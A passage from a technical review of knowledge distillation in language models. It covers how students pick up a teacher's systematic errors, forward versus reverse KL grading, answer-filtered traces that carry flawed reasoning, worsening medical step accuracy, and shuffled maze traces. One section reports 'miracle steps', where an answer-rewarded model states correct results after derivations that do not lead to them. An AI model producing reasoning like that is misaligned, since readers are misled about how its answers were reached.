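The spread makes sense because a student trained only on examples of the wrong rule has no evidence about where the rule stops applying, and nothing in the loss discourages it from applying the rule more widely. A real teacher with one consistent mistake would also write many correct traces, which would show the student where the rule stops. The student's flaw would be harder to detect, because it would make the mistake reliably in one situation and look competent everywhere else.

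Liu and colleagues also trained models on ten misconceptions at once. These models reproduced each misconception and still solved equations correctly when asked to. However, 5 to 80 examples per misconception, about what a classroom could supply, were not enough. A teacher's rare mistake may therefore fail to transfer because the training set contains too few examples of it.

Students needed the written steps to learn the misconception. When Liu and colleagues trained students on the wrong final answers alone, the students never learned it, however much data they used. An answer of x = −1 doesn't show that a sign changed two lines earlier. Havrilla and Iyer found that written steps protect students from scattered errors. For systematic errors, though, the steps seem to make copying possible. Yu and colleagues' students didn't memorise wrong answers, but they could still have learned a wrong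 rule from the steps.

### Rules that nobody meant to teach

A student can also pick up a false rule from training texts that are all correct. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such cases in Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 with public training data. About 250 examples in that data reject a false claim about an invention. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says he did not. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format too. For example, it denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

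To check whether these examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of them. Models trained on fewer of these examples denied fewer true inventions, as did models trained with added examples that confirm true ones. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. As in the algebra experiment, the student needed examples from both sides of the boundary.

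Another case affects mathematical reasoning directly. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, about 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the solutions use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these solutions it sometimes makes up the program's output.

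Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the SymPy outputs it invented were often wrong. The habit survived later reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewards correct answers. But reinforcement learning repaired nearly all the damage from corrupted traces in Misra and colleagues' experiment. Whether reinforcement learning removes a flaw may therefore depend on how often the training problems trigger that flaw.

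Similar failures appear in much stronger models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues could not trace this failure to its source because the training data is not public.

### When the teacher grades instead of writing

In on-policy distillation, where the teacher only grades the student's text, the student may never see the teacher's mistake written out. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student learns the mistake anyway. The tasks involved lists and database queries rather than arithmetic traces, but the researchers controlled which error each teacher made and could check whether the student made it too.

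In the main task, a model receives eight items, such as products that match a shopping query, and returns a list with a score for each. The researchers removed the eighth item from each training list with a probability of 20%, then fine-tuned the teachers on these lists. The teachers ended the list one item early in 19% to 22% of their samples, but the students did so in at most one of 808.

The teacher's grades can take two forms, which differ in how they measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), the two measures, known as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, are

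forward KL = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

reverse KL = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives low probability to a token the teacher often uses. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token the student rarely writes adds little to the loss. Recent training recipes use reverse KL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text behaves like forward KL, because the tokens come from the teacher.

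Li, Jiang and colleagues trained students with each type of grade for 42 steps, using the same prompts, teachers and learning rate. They also fine-tuned students on text the teacher had written. The table shows how often each teacher made the error and how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate.

| Student | Teacher's error rate (%) | Fine-tuning on teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
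|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

The fine-tuned students started from a different point than the reverse-KL runs and trained for 71 steps instead of 42. When Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned from the same starting point as those runs, for 42 steps and at the same learning rate, its error rate still rose by 10.1 points.

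Reverse KL brought Qwen3-1.7B's probabilities closer to the teacher's, mostly in the scores it gave to items. It reduced the gap at the decision to close the list by less than 1%, while forward KL reduced it by more than 70%.

### Why a rare error moves slowly

After the seventh item, the student either closes the list or continues. Let p be the student's probability of closing early and q the teacher's. The student's log-odds are z = log(p / (1 − p)), which rise as closing becomes more likely. If training could adjust this decision directly, at a learning rate η, the log-odds would change at these rates:

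reverse KL: dz/dt = 2ηp(1 − p)[log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

forward KL: dz/dt = 2η(q − p)

Both rates are zero when p equals q, so both methods should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate. Reverse KL can be slower because its rate contains the factor p(1 − p). With q = 0.2, p = 0.0007 and η = 1, the log-odds rise at a rate of 0.40 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL, about a fiftieth as fast. If the student already closes early in 10% of cases, the rates are 0.20 and 0.15, so reverse KL is slow only when the student rarely closes early.

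The researchers first tested two simpler explanations. One was that reverse KL changed the model less overall. With ten times the learning rate, however, it made slightly larger updates than forward KL and still raised the error rate by less than a point on average, compared with about 23 points for forward KL. The other was that the student almost never closed early, so it never learned how the teacher scored doing so. A version of reverse KL that scored every possible token at each position removed this problem, but the error still barely appeared within 42 steps.

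At only the decision after the seventh item, they then enlarged the reverse-KL gradient to the size it would have had under forward KL, without changing its direction. This change alone made Qwen3-1.7B close early in 20% of samples and Llama-3.2-3B in 24%. A smaller increase, to three times the gradient's original size, raised Qwen3-1.7B's error rate to 7%.

Conversely, shrinking the forward-KL gradient at that decision to the reverse-KL size lowered the error rate from 17% to 9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 21% to zero for Llama-3.2-3B. This is strong evidence that the strength of the signal at that one decision causes most of the difference. Qwen3-1.7B's remaining 9% shows that training at other positions can also affect the decision, since all positions share the same parameters.

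The equations predict timing less accurately. For Qwen3-1.7B, they predict that reverse KL will add 1.7 points within 42 steps, but the observed rise was almost zero. They also predict that no run will adopt the error within 210 steps, but at least one did.

### Longer training and students that already err

When Li, Jiang and colleagues extended reverse-KL training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs adopted the error and ended close to the teacher's rate. The other five made the error in at most one of 800 samples at every check. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs adopted it. All five Qwen3 runs trained with the version that grades every possible token had adopted it by step 84. So a short run without the error is weak evidence that the student will never adopt it.

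The delay disappeared when the student already made the error occasionally. The researchers prepared Qwen3 students with different starting error rates and gave each 42 steps of reverse-KL training. The error rate rose by 1 point in a student that started at 0.05%, by almost 12 points in one that started at 0.11%, and by about 20 points, to roughly the teacher's level, in one that started at 1.3%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the change from a small to a large increase came at a somewhat higher starting rate, between 0.09% and 0.33%.

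A student can also pick up a rare error while learning a common habit from its teacher. One Qwen3 student often wrote past the end of the list and never closed it early. Reverse KL training with a teacher that had the early-closing error taught the student to stop in the right place, but also raised its rate of early closing by 9 points. A teacher without the error corrected the overrun just as well and left early closing almost unchanged. Learning to stop after the eighth item apparently made the student more likely to stop after the seventh when the teacher's feedback also favored stopping there.

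Some recipes push the student beyond the teacher by exaggerating the ways the teacher differs from the student's starting point. This had little effect on an error that hadn't transferred, but it greatly amplified one that had. With a strong setting, the student that initially closed early 1.3% of the time rose by 48 points, to more than twice its teacher's rate.

These results suggest that reverse KL would give little protection against a sign error. Ho and colleagues found that small models already make calculation slips, and a rate of one wrong sign in a thousand brackets would exceed the switch point seen in Qwen3. An unusual rule that the student never follows on its own might take longer to transfer. The researchers did not test either case in arithmetic.

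Their one experiment with mathematics looked at wording instead of errors. They listed phrases that the teacher used more than the student did, and checked how many the student adopted during reverse-KL training. A phrase's initial rarity made almost no difference, and the student typically closed 97% of the gap in usage even for phrases missing from all 1,024 of its initial samples. This doesn't contradict the delay, because the training had about 57 times the budget of the list experiments and most of the phrases combined words that the student already used.

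### What a greedy test misses

The teachers in these experiments made their error in only about a fifth of cases, so greedy decoding should hide it. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's greedy lists were valid, but it ended 13% of its sampled lists too early. At that rate, a set of ten sampled lists has a 76% chance of including at least one that is too short. Greedy tests showed some damage in the Llama and Olmo students, however. Li, Jiang and colleagues recommend measuring errors on sampled outputs as well as greedy ones.

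They also tested errors in SQL, a language for querying databases. In the error most like a wrong number in an arithmetic trace, a teacher sometimes wrote "LIMIT 2" instead of "LIMIT 1", which makes a query return up to two rows rather than one. The teacher made this error in 12.9% of the relevant queries. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained with forward KL made it in 13.5%, and one trained with reverse KL never made it.

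That error is a single token long, and longer errors transferred only in part. One teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's product code with a particular false code ten tokens long. After forward-KL training, the student departed from the real codes in 12.3% of samples but never wrote the teacher's false one. Another teacher added a fixed sentence after some SQL queries, and its student learned to keep writing after the query but not to write that sentence. Both students learned where to depart from the correct text but not what to write next, because the teacher can grade the later tokens of an error only if the student has already written the first ones. A wrong sign is a single token, so it would be easier to pass on than a mistaken argument several lines long.

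### When the teacher follows the student's error

Another weakness of on-policy distillation is that the teacher must grade text that already contains the student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how well a teacher handles such text in mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The researchers cut the student's solutions at several points and had the teacher continue from each cut.

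One experiment used 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. When the teacher solved these problems from the beginning, it got 82% of its answers right. When it continued from about seven eighths of the way through the student's solution, it got 29% right. It finished with the student's wrong answer in 35% of these continuations, compared with 1% of its attempts from the beginning. The length of the text does not explain the drop, since the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 93% when it continued from correct solutions.

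The teacher could still recognise many of the errors. The researchers asked it to list the mistakes in these solutions, and another model judged 73% to 81% of the listed mistakes to be real. The share was no lower for solutions that the teacher continued badly. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the teacher missed, and the judge may have been wrong in some cases.

The student can therefore get good scores for wrong reasoning. If it has mistakenly written 5 − 2x − 6 = 1, the next line, −1 − 2x = 1, follows correctly, and a teacher that continues from the text as written will assign it a high probability. The researchers compared short continuations that corrected an error with ones that carried on from it. The ordinary scores favoured the correction by only 0.24 in log-probability per token. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher would reach the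 right answer less than a fifth of the time.

The proposed remedy, CriticOPD, uses the teacher's ability to spot mistakes. The teacher is given the correct answer and lists the errors in a failed solution. The student then uses that list to rewrite everything after the last error. The teacher also has the list when it grades the rewrite, but the student learns to produce the text without the list. With the list, the teacher's preference for corrections rose to 1.47 per token.

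CriticOPD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. When the student and teacher saw only the correct answer, without the critique, the average dropped to 48.7%, perhaps because the student learned to state answers without deriving them. Lee and colleagues found similar damage in traces written towards a known answer.

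### Why more data doesn't cure a biased teacher

Scattered errors tend to cancel out as a training set grows, but systematic errors remain. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove a version of this for statistical models and show that a biased teacher can still be useful if it estimates the student's errors instead of supplying answers.

Suppose a teacher always outputs half of the true value. If the true value is 10, a student that copies the teacher will output 5, however many examples it sees. Now suppose the student starts at 0 and repeatedly adds the teacher's estimate of its remaining error. The error is 10, so the teacher outputs 5 and the student moves to 5. The remaining error is now 5, so the teacher outputs 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5. The next step takes the student to 8.75, and further steps bring it closer to 10, even though the teacher still halves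 every value.

Yamamoto and Wainwright study kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and shrinks its predictions towards zero. They construct cases in which a student that copies such a teacher keeps an error above a fixed level, no matter how many examples it sees or how it adjusts its own settings. When the teacher estimates the student's errors instead, the student's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2α+1)), the best rate any method can achieve. Here n is the number of examples, and α and β describe how complex the problem is on the teacher's and student's data. If α and β are both 1, a thousand times more data cuts the squared error about a hundredfold.

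Yamamoto and Wainwright also report experiments with small neural networks and image classification, but none with language models. Their method needs some examples with known correct answers, from which the teacher learns to estimate errors. The teacher must also get the direction of the error roughly right. If it always reversed the sign, it would push the student further from the truth in every round.

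## Can answers improve while the written reasoning gets worse?

Answers can improve while the written reasoning gets worse. In the clearest case, an 8-billion-parameter student trained on a stronger model's medical reasoning got more exam questions right, while the share of its steps that a judge marked as wrong rose from 31% to 50%. The teacher's rate was only 17%, so the student can't simply have copied the teacher's mistakes. Most of the experiments described so far scored only final answers and would have missed a change like this. The evidence is strongest in medicine and mixed in mathematics.

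### Right answers with flawed steps

Researchers knew that right answers can come with bad reasoning well before they audited distilled students. In 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reported a hand check of solutions to 100 problems from the MATH dataset, written by Minerva, a mathematics model with 62 billion parameters. About 8% of the right answers came with incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest, though each level had only 20 problems. On problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, about 30% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning.

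Rare successes matter for training because a teacher may need many attempts to produce a right answer to a hard problem. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a formula for the risk. Suppose that a share α of a model's attempts at a problem are truly correct, and that the answer check accepts a share ε of the others. Then

flawed share of accepted traces = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

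If 2% of attempts are correct and 5% of the incorrect ones pass the check, a hundred attempts produce on average 2 sound traces and 4.9 flawed ones that pass, so about 71% of the accepted traces are flawed. The table keeps ε at 5% and varies how often the model is truly correct.

| Truly correct attempts | Accepted attempts | Flawed share of accepted traces |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 17% |
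| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 91% |

Making more attempts at a problem doesn't change that problem's flawed share, but it does change which problems enter the training set. A problem from the 2% row yields at least one accepted trace 13% of the time with two attempts and 68% of the time with 16. For a problem from the 50% row, the chance rises from 77% to nearly 100%. Suppose a training set draws equally on these two kinds of problem and keeps one accepted trace per problem. Going from two attempts to 16 then raises the set's flawed share from 14% to 32%. If the set kept every accepted trace, its expected flawed share would stay at about 12%, because the easier problems would supply most of the traces.

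Rao and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen3-8B, which made up to eight attempts at each problem. Three mathematicians with PhDs read 300 traces that had passed an answer check. For problems with one right and one wrong answer in the first two attempts, 28% of the accepted traces were flawed. The share was 35% when the first accepted answer came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. These figures leave out problems that the model always solved, so they overstate the model's rate of flawed traces across all problems. Each trace had only one reader, who did not know which group it came from.

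Model judges found far fewer flaws. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% of accepted traces in the three groups, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model rejected 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4%. A training set filtered with one of these judges could therefore still contain many false positives.

More attempts also make it easier to match a wrong reference answer. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0 and had Llama-3.1-8B search for matching traces. It found one for 4.3% of the altered problems with two attempts per problem, and for 28.1% with 16 attempts. But after four rounds of training the model to prefer accepted traces over rejected ones, the 16-attempt version reached 19.1% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the two-attempt version. The training set with more false positives still produced better answers, though the larger search had also found many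 more usable examples.

### Reaching the answer by another route

Some false positives arise because a model can produce the answer without the reasoning that leads to it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained by rewarding only the final answer. Human annotators sorted its false positives into six types. In one type, an invalid method happens to give the right answer, as when someone cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, called a miracle step, the model writes the correct result after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

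They then made the model answer without writing any steps. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems. This rate was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers in pretraining, but this evidence is only correlational.

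Scores can fall sharply when the reasoning is judged as well as the answer. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but a solution that Gemini-2.5-Pro judged sound for only 27%. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the whole solution according to a problem-specific marking scheme, the share of problems with a solution judged sound rose to 63%, so the flawed reasoning was partly due to what the original reward measured.

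Larger models don't necessarily produce fewer false positives, which are solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions to competition problems by hand. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower false-positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. They warn that training on traces filtered by final answer may teach a model answers rather than methods. They did not test this by training a student model, and a single measurement of the false-positive rate can't show whether training changed it.

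### A medical student before and after distillation

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the same student before and after distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote traces for the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a multiple-choice dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

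The student answered 1,273 new questions with four options each. By the usual measures, distillation worked. Greedy accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 sampled answers rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

To measure the reasoning, they took one sampled trace per question and split it into steps. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and a single step, and instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and label the step correct, wrong or uncertain. The step error rate excludes the uncertain steps, about 9% of the total. The table shows the results, with per-trace counts calculated from the published totals.

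| Traces from | Vote accuracy (%) | Step error rate (%) | Wrong steps per trace | Correct steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 74.7 | 30.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Student taught by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4 | 50.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Student taught by Qwen3-14B | 78.8 | 41.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | – | 17.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The distilled student lost more correct steps than it gained wrong ones. The loss of correct steps alone would have raised the error rate to about 43%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the full increase. But the student's traces still contain about a third more wrong steps than before.

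Step errors increased even when the answers were right. On 784 questions, the audited traces from before and after distillation both chose the correct option, but the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A trace can, for example, wrongly exclude a disease that wasn't the answer and still pick the right option. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept all the traces from these questions for training the next student. When both traces were wrong, the step error rate rose from 49.4% to 74.8%.

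The result also held for other medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the distilled student's accuracy barely changed (59.6% to 59.4%), but its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On 298 harder clinical cases from MedBullets5, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4% and the error rate from 65.5% to 78.4%. The researchers split these traces into chunks of sentences, so the clinical error rates aren't comparable with the others. The number of wrong chunks hardly changed (1,112 to 1,137), while the number of correct ones fell from 587 to 314.

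### More errors than the teacher

If the student had copied its teacher's error frequencies, its error rate would have fallen to about 17%, well below where it started. The training traces probably had even fewer errors, because they all reached the right answer. Something about learning to write like the teacher must have produced errors that the teacher would not have made.

The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, wrote its traces with its thinking mode off and is less reliable on medical questions than DeepSeek-V3.2. Jiang and colleagues measured a step error rate of 31.5% for it in a separate audit of 500 questions, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the full test. If students mainly copied mistakes, Qwen3-14B's student should have done worse than DeepSeek-V3.2's, but its error rate rose about half as much. This result depends on using Kimi-K2.6 as the judge, because the two students' error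 rates were close under two other judge models, at 17.3% and 15.6% with one and 26.0% and 26.4% with the other.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learns the form of an expert's explanation without the knowledge to fill it in correctly. This is compatible with the behavioural hypothesis, in which the student supplies most of the facts itself. To imitate a specialist's style, the student has to make specific claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses, even when it lacks the facts. Tang and colleagues' repair model similarly made up function names. However, the audit did not measure what the student knew, and there was no student trained on fully checked traces to compare it with.

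If missing knowledge is the cause, larger students should be less affected. The researchers repeated the experiment on 500 questions with other students and one trace per question.

| Student | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Step error rate before (%) | Step error rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
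| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

Step error rates rose less in the two larger Qwen3 students than in the two 8-billion-parameter ones, but they still rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. The rise was no smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

### Where the extra right answers came from

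Distillation mostly helped on questions that the student already answered correctly some of the time. Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the student picked the correct option in 64 attempts before distillation. Distillation changed the student's most common answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. The correct option had been the second most common answer on 196 questions, and distillation corrected 123 of these. It corrected only seven of the 48 questions on which the student had never picked the correct option.

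A small shift in the samples can change the result of a vote. If 30 of 64 samples choose a wrong option, 28 choose the right one and six are scattered, moving two votes (3% of the total) from the wrong option to the right one reverses the result. Across all the questions, the average share of samples with the right answer rose by only 4.7 points, about half the gain in vote accuracy. Someone who reads a single trace therefore sees a smaller improvement in answers than the gain in vote accuracy. Yu and colleagues' student models also improved at mathematics mainly by becoming more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

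Answers can improve while the written reasoning gets worse because choosing among four options requires little information, and a general shift in the student's preferences can improve the choice. A reasoning trace makes several specific claims, and choosing the correct letter doesn't show whether most of them are true. The extra errors didn't come only from difficult questions that the student had just learned to answer. In the 500-question audit, the step error rate also rose by an average of 6.0 points per question where the vote had been right from the start, and by 10.9 points where the correct option had been in second place.

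Another possible explanation is that the distilled student settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues interrupted the traces at different points and measured how likely each student was to give the answer it eventually chose. Before any reasoning, the average probability of that answer was 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 in the distilled one. The distilled student also settled on its answer slightly later. These results count against the explanation in its simple form, but they don't show that the false steps helped the student choose.

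The distilled student used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so readers could not tell from the wording of its traces that more of the steps were wrong. A step with such a word was still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than one without, but the error rate had risen for both.

### How much depends on the judge?

The size of the increase depends heavily on using Kimi-K2.6 as the judge. With GLM-4-32B, given the same instructions for a subset of 500 questions, the step error rate was 9.7% before distillation and 17.3% after. With Hunyuan-A13B, it was 18.2% and 26.0%. The error rate rose with all three judges, but the smaller two left more than half of the steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, their increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 percentage points. Kimi-K2.6's increase stays at about 18 points whether its undecided steps count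 as correct or wrong.

The distilled student's style might also have raised its measured error rate. The original student often wrote numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smoother prose, so Jiang and colleagues had the two styles swapped and the steps judged again. The error rates were 26.1% for the original student and 47.7% for the distilled one, slightly further apart than before. Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the traces, checked that their meaning was unchanged and judged the results, so distortions it introduced could have gone undetected. Splitting all the traces into chunks of sentences or fixed numbers of words gave smaller average gaps of 13 to 15 points per question, which suggests that the original way of dividing steps accounts for some of the increase.

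Most of the gap also remained when the judge couldn't see the correct answer, at 28.8% before distillation and 46.2% after. But for steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, the error rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, compared with a rise from 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge could see the answer. A judge that knows the answer may mark a reasonable possibility as an error because it later turns out to be wrong.

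If the judge scores each step separately, one false claim that leads to three more may count as four errors, so a propagated error weighs more than a local one. The step error rate measures how much of the text is false, which is what matters to a reader, but not how many separate mistakes the student made.

A clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the original student, 40.7% for the distilled student and 2.4% for the teacher. Most of the errors the expert flagged were medical falsehoods. If the steps were divided evenly among the three models, the 13-point gap between the two students has a standard error of roughly 9 points, so the review alone can't rule out chance. The 38-point gap between the distilled student and its teacher is much too large to be due to chance. The review is also not fully independent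 of the judge, because the researchers weighted the expert's labels using Kimi-K2.6's overall proportions.

### Mathematics, science and a weaker student

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar audit on GSM8K with a separate Qwen3-8B student trained on the teacher's solutions to those word problems. The student's accuracy barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.6%, while its step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. This student also ended up with a higher error rate than its teacher, whose rate was 8.8%. But the teacher's rate was higher than the student's before training, so copying is a more plausible explanation here than in the medical experiment.

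The GSM8K result looks less serious in raw counts. Over 1,319 problems, the judge found 781 wrong steps before distillation and 818 after. The error rate rose mainly because the traces became shorter, with the number of correct steps falling from 10,822 to 6,415. The number of uncertain steps rose from 80 to 1,125, so the error rate increased by 3.1 percentage points if those steps count as correct, or 15.9 if they count as wrong. The student may have learned to skip routine steps, which would raise the error rate without adding mistakes. On a sample of 500 harder problems from MATH, the teacher's steps were again less reliable than the original student's.

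Even if few steps are wrong, many traces can contain an error. If 6.7% of steps were wrong and errors were independent, 46% of nine-step traces would contain at least one error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored whole traces and found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of the correct GSM8K answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its automatic score isn't equivalent to a count of wrong steps, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the 46%.

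On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, reasoning did not clearly get worse. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. The error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6% when averaged by step, but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question. Jiang and colleagues point out that these explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, and that the student model had already learned most of the material.

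Formal logic is an even more favourable case, because the rules determine whether each step follows. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited a model fine-tuned on correct proofs and found that, in attempts that reached the right answer, 98.2% of its assertions followed logically from the premises or from what it had already established. The audit did not cover the model before fine-tuning, but it shows that fine-tuning can produce reliable steps when the training traces are sound and the student can learn the rules from them.

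Mistral-7B was the only student in the medical experiments whose reasoning seemed to improve, with a step error rate that fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. It started with much lower accuracy than the others, and Jiang and colleagues think the teacher's traces taught it medical content that the stronger students already had. But the improvement may not be real, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps count as errors, its error rate was about 57% both before and after.

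## Does a trace have to make sense to be useful?

A trace doesn't always have to make sense to raise a student's accuracy. In one maze experiment, students trained on traces from different mazes wrote only invalid traces, yet they found about as many routes as students trained on correct traces, and sometimes many more. But irrelevant traces helped little on word problems with many dependent steps, and they didn't help a pretrained model that could learn mazes from answers alone.

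Most of these experiments keep the final answers correct and damage only the traces. The training examples are therefore extreme false positives, and any loss of accuracy must come from the traces.

### A maze search that a program can check

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next and a closed list of cells it has dealt with. It gives each open cell n the score

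f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and opens that cell's free neighbours. If the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (4, 3), the neighbour (2, 1) scores 1 + 4 = 5 and the neighbour (1, 0) scores 1 + 6 = 7, so A* tries (2, 1) first.

Each entry in a trace records one cell being opened or closed, with its coordinates and the two parts of its score. A program replays the entries and rejects the trace if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that was never opened or ends before reaching the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives. A route counts as correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it isn't the shortest.

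After training on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, one model found a route in 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those routes came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on a different type of maze, solved 56.2% of mazes of that type, and 81.1% of its correct routes had valid traces. Correct routes had invalid traces more often on harder mazes, as correct answers did on harder word problems in the work of Puduppully and colleagues. A third model was trained only on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

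These figures make the traces look worse than they are, because a single error makes a whole trace invalid. Each entry takes about five tokens, so the longest traces have roughly 850 entries. If errors were independent, a validity of 51.8% for traces that long would mean one error in about 1,300 entries. The model could also still read the correct route from the rest of the trace if the error lay on a dead end. In 7% to 8% of responses, the trace broke no rule of A* but led to a different route from the model's answer, which is stronger evidence that routes can depart from traces.

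### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct route but had the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while caves and mazes with random walls can have them.

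| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

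The models trained on swapped traces inherited the flaw completely and never wrote a valid trace, but this didn't make their answers worse. On Wilson mazes, they also did far better than models trained on answers alone. The table has no answers-only model for random walls, so it doesn't show how much the swapped traces helped there.

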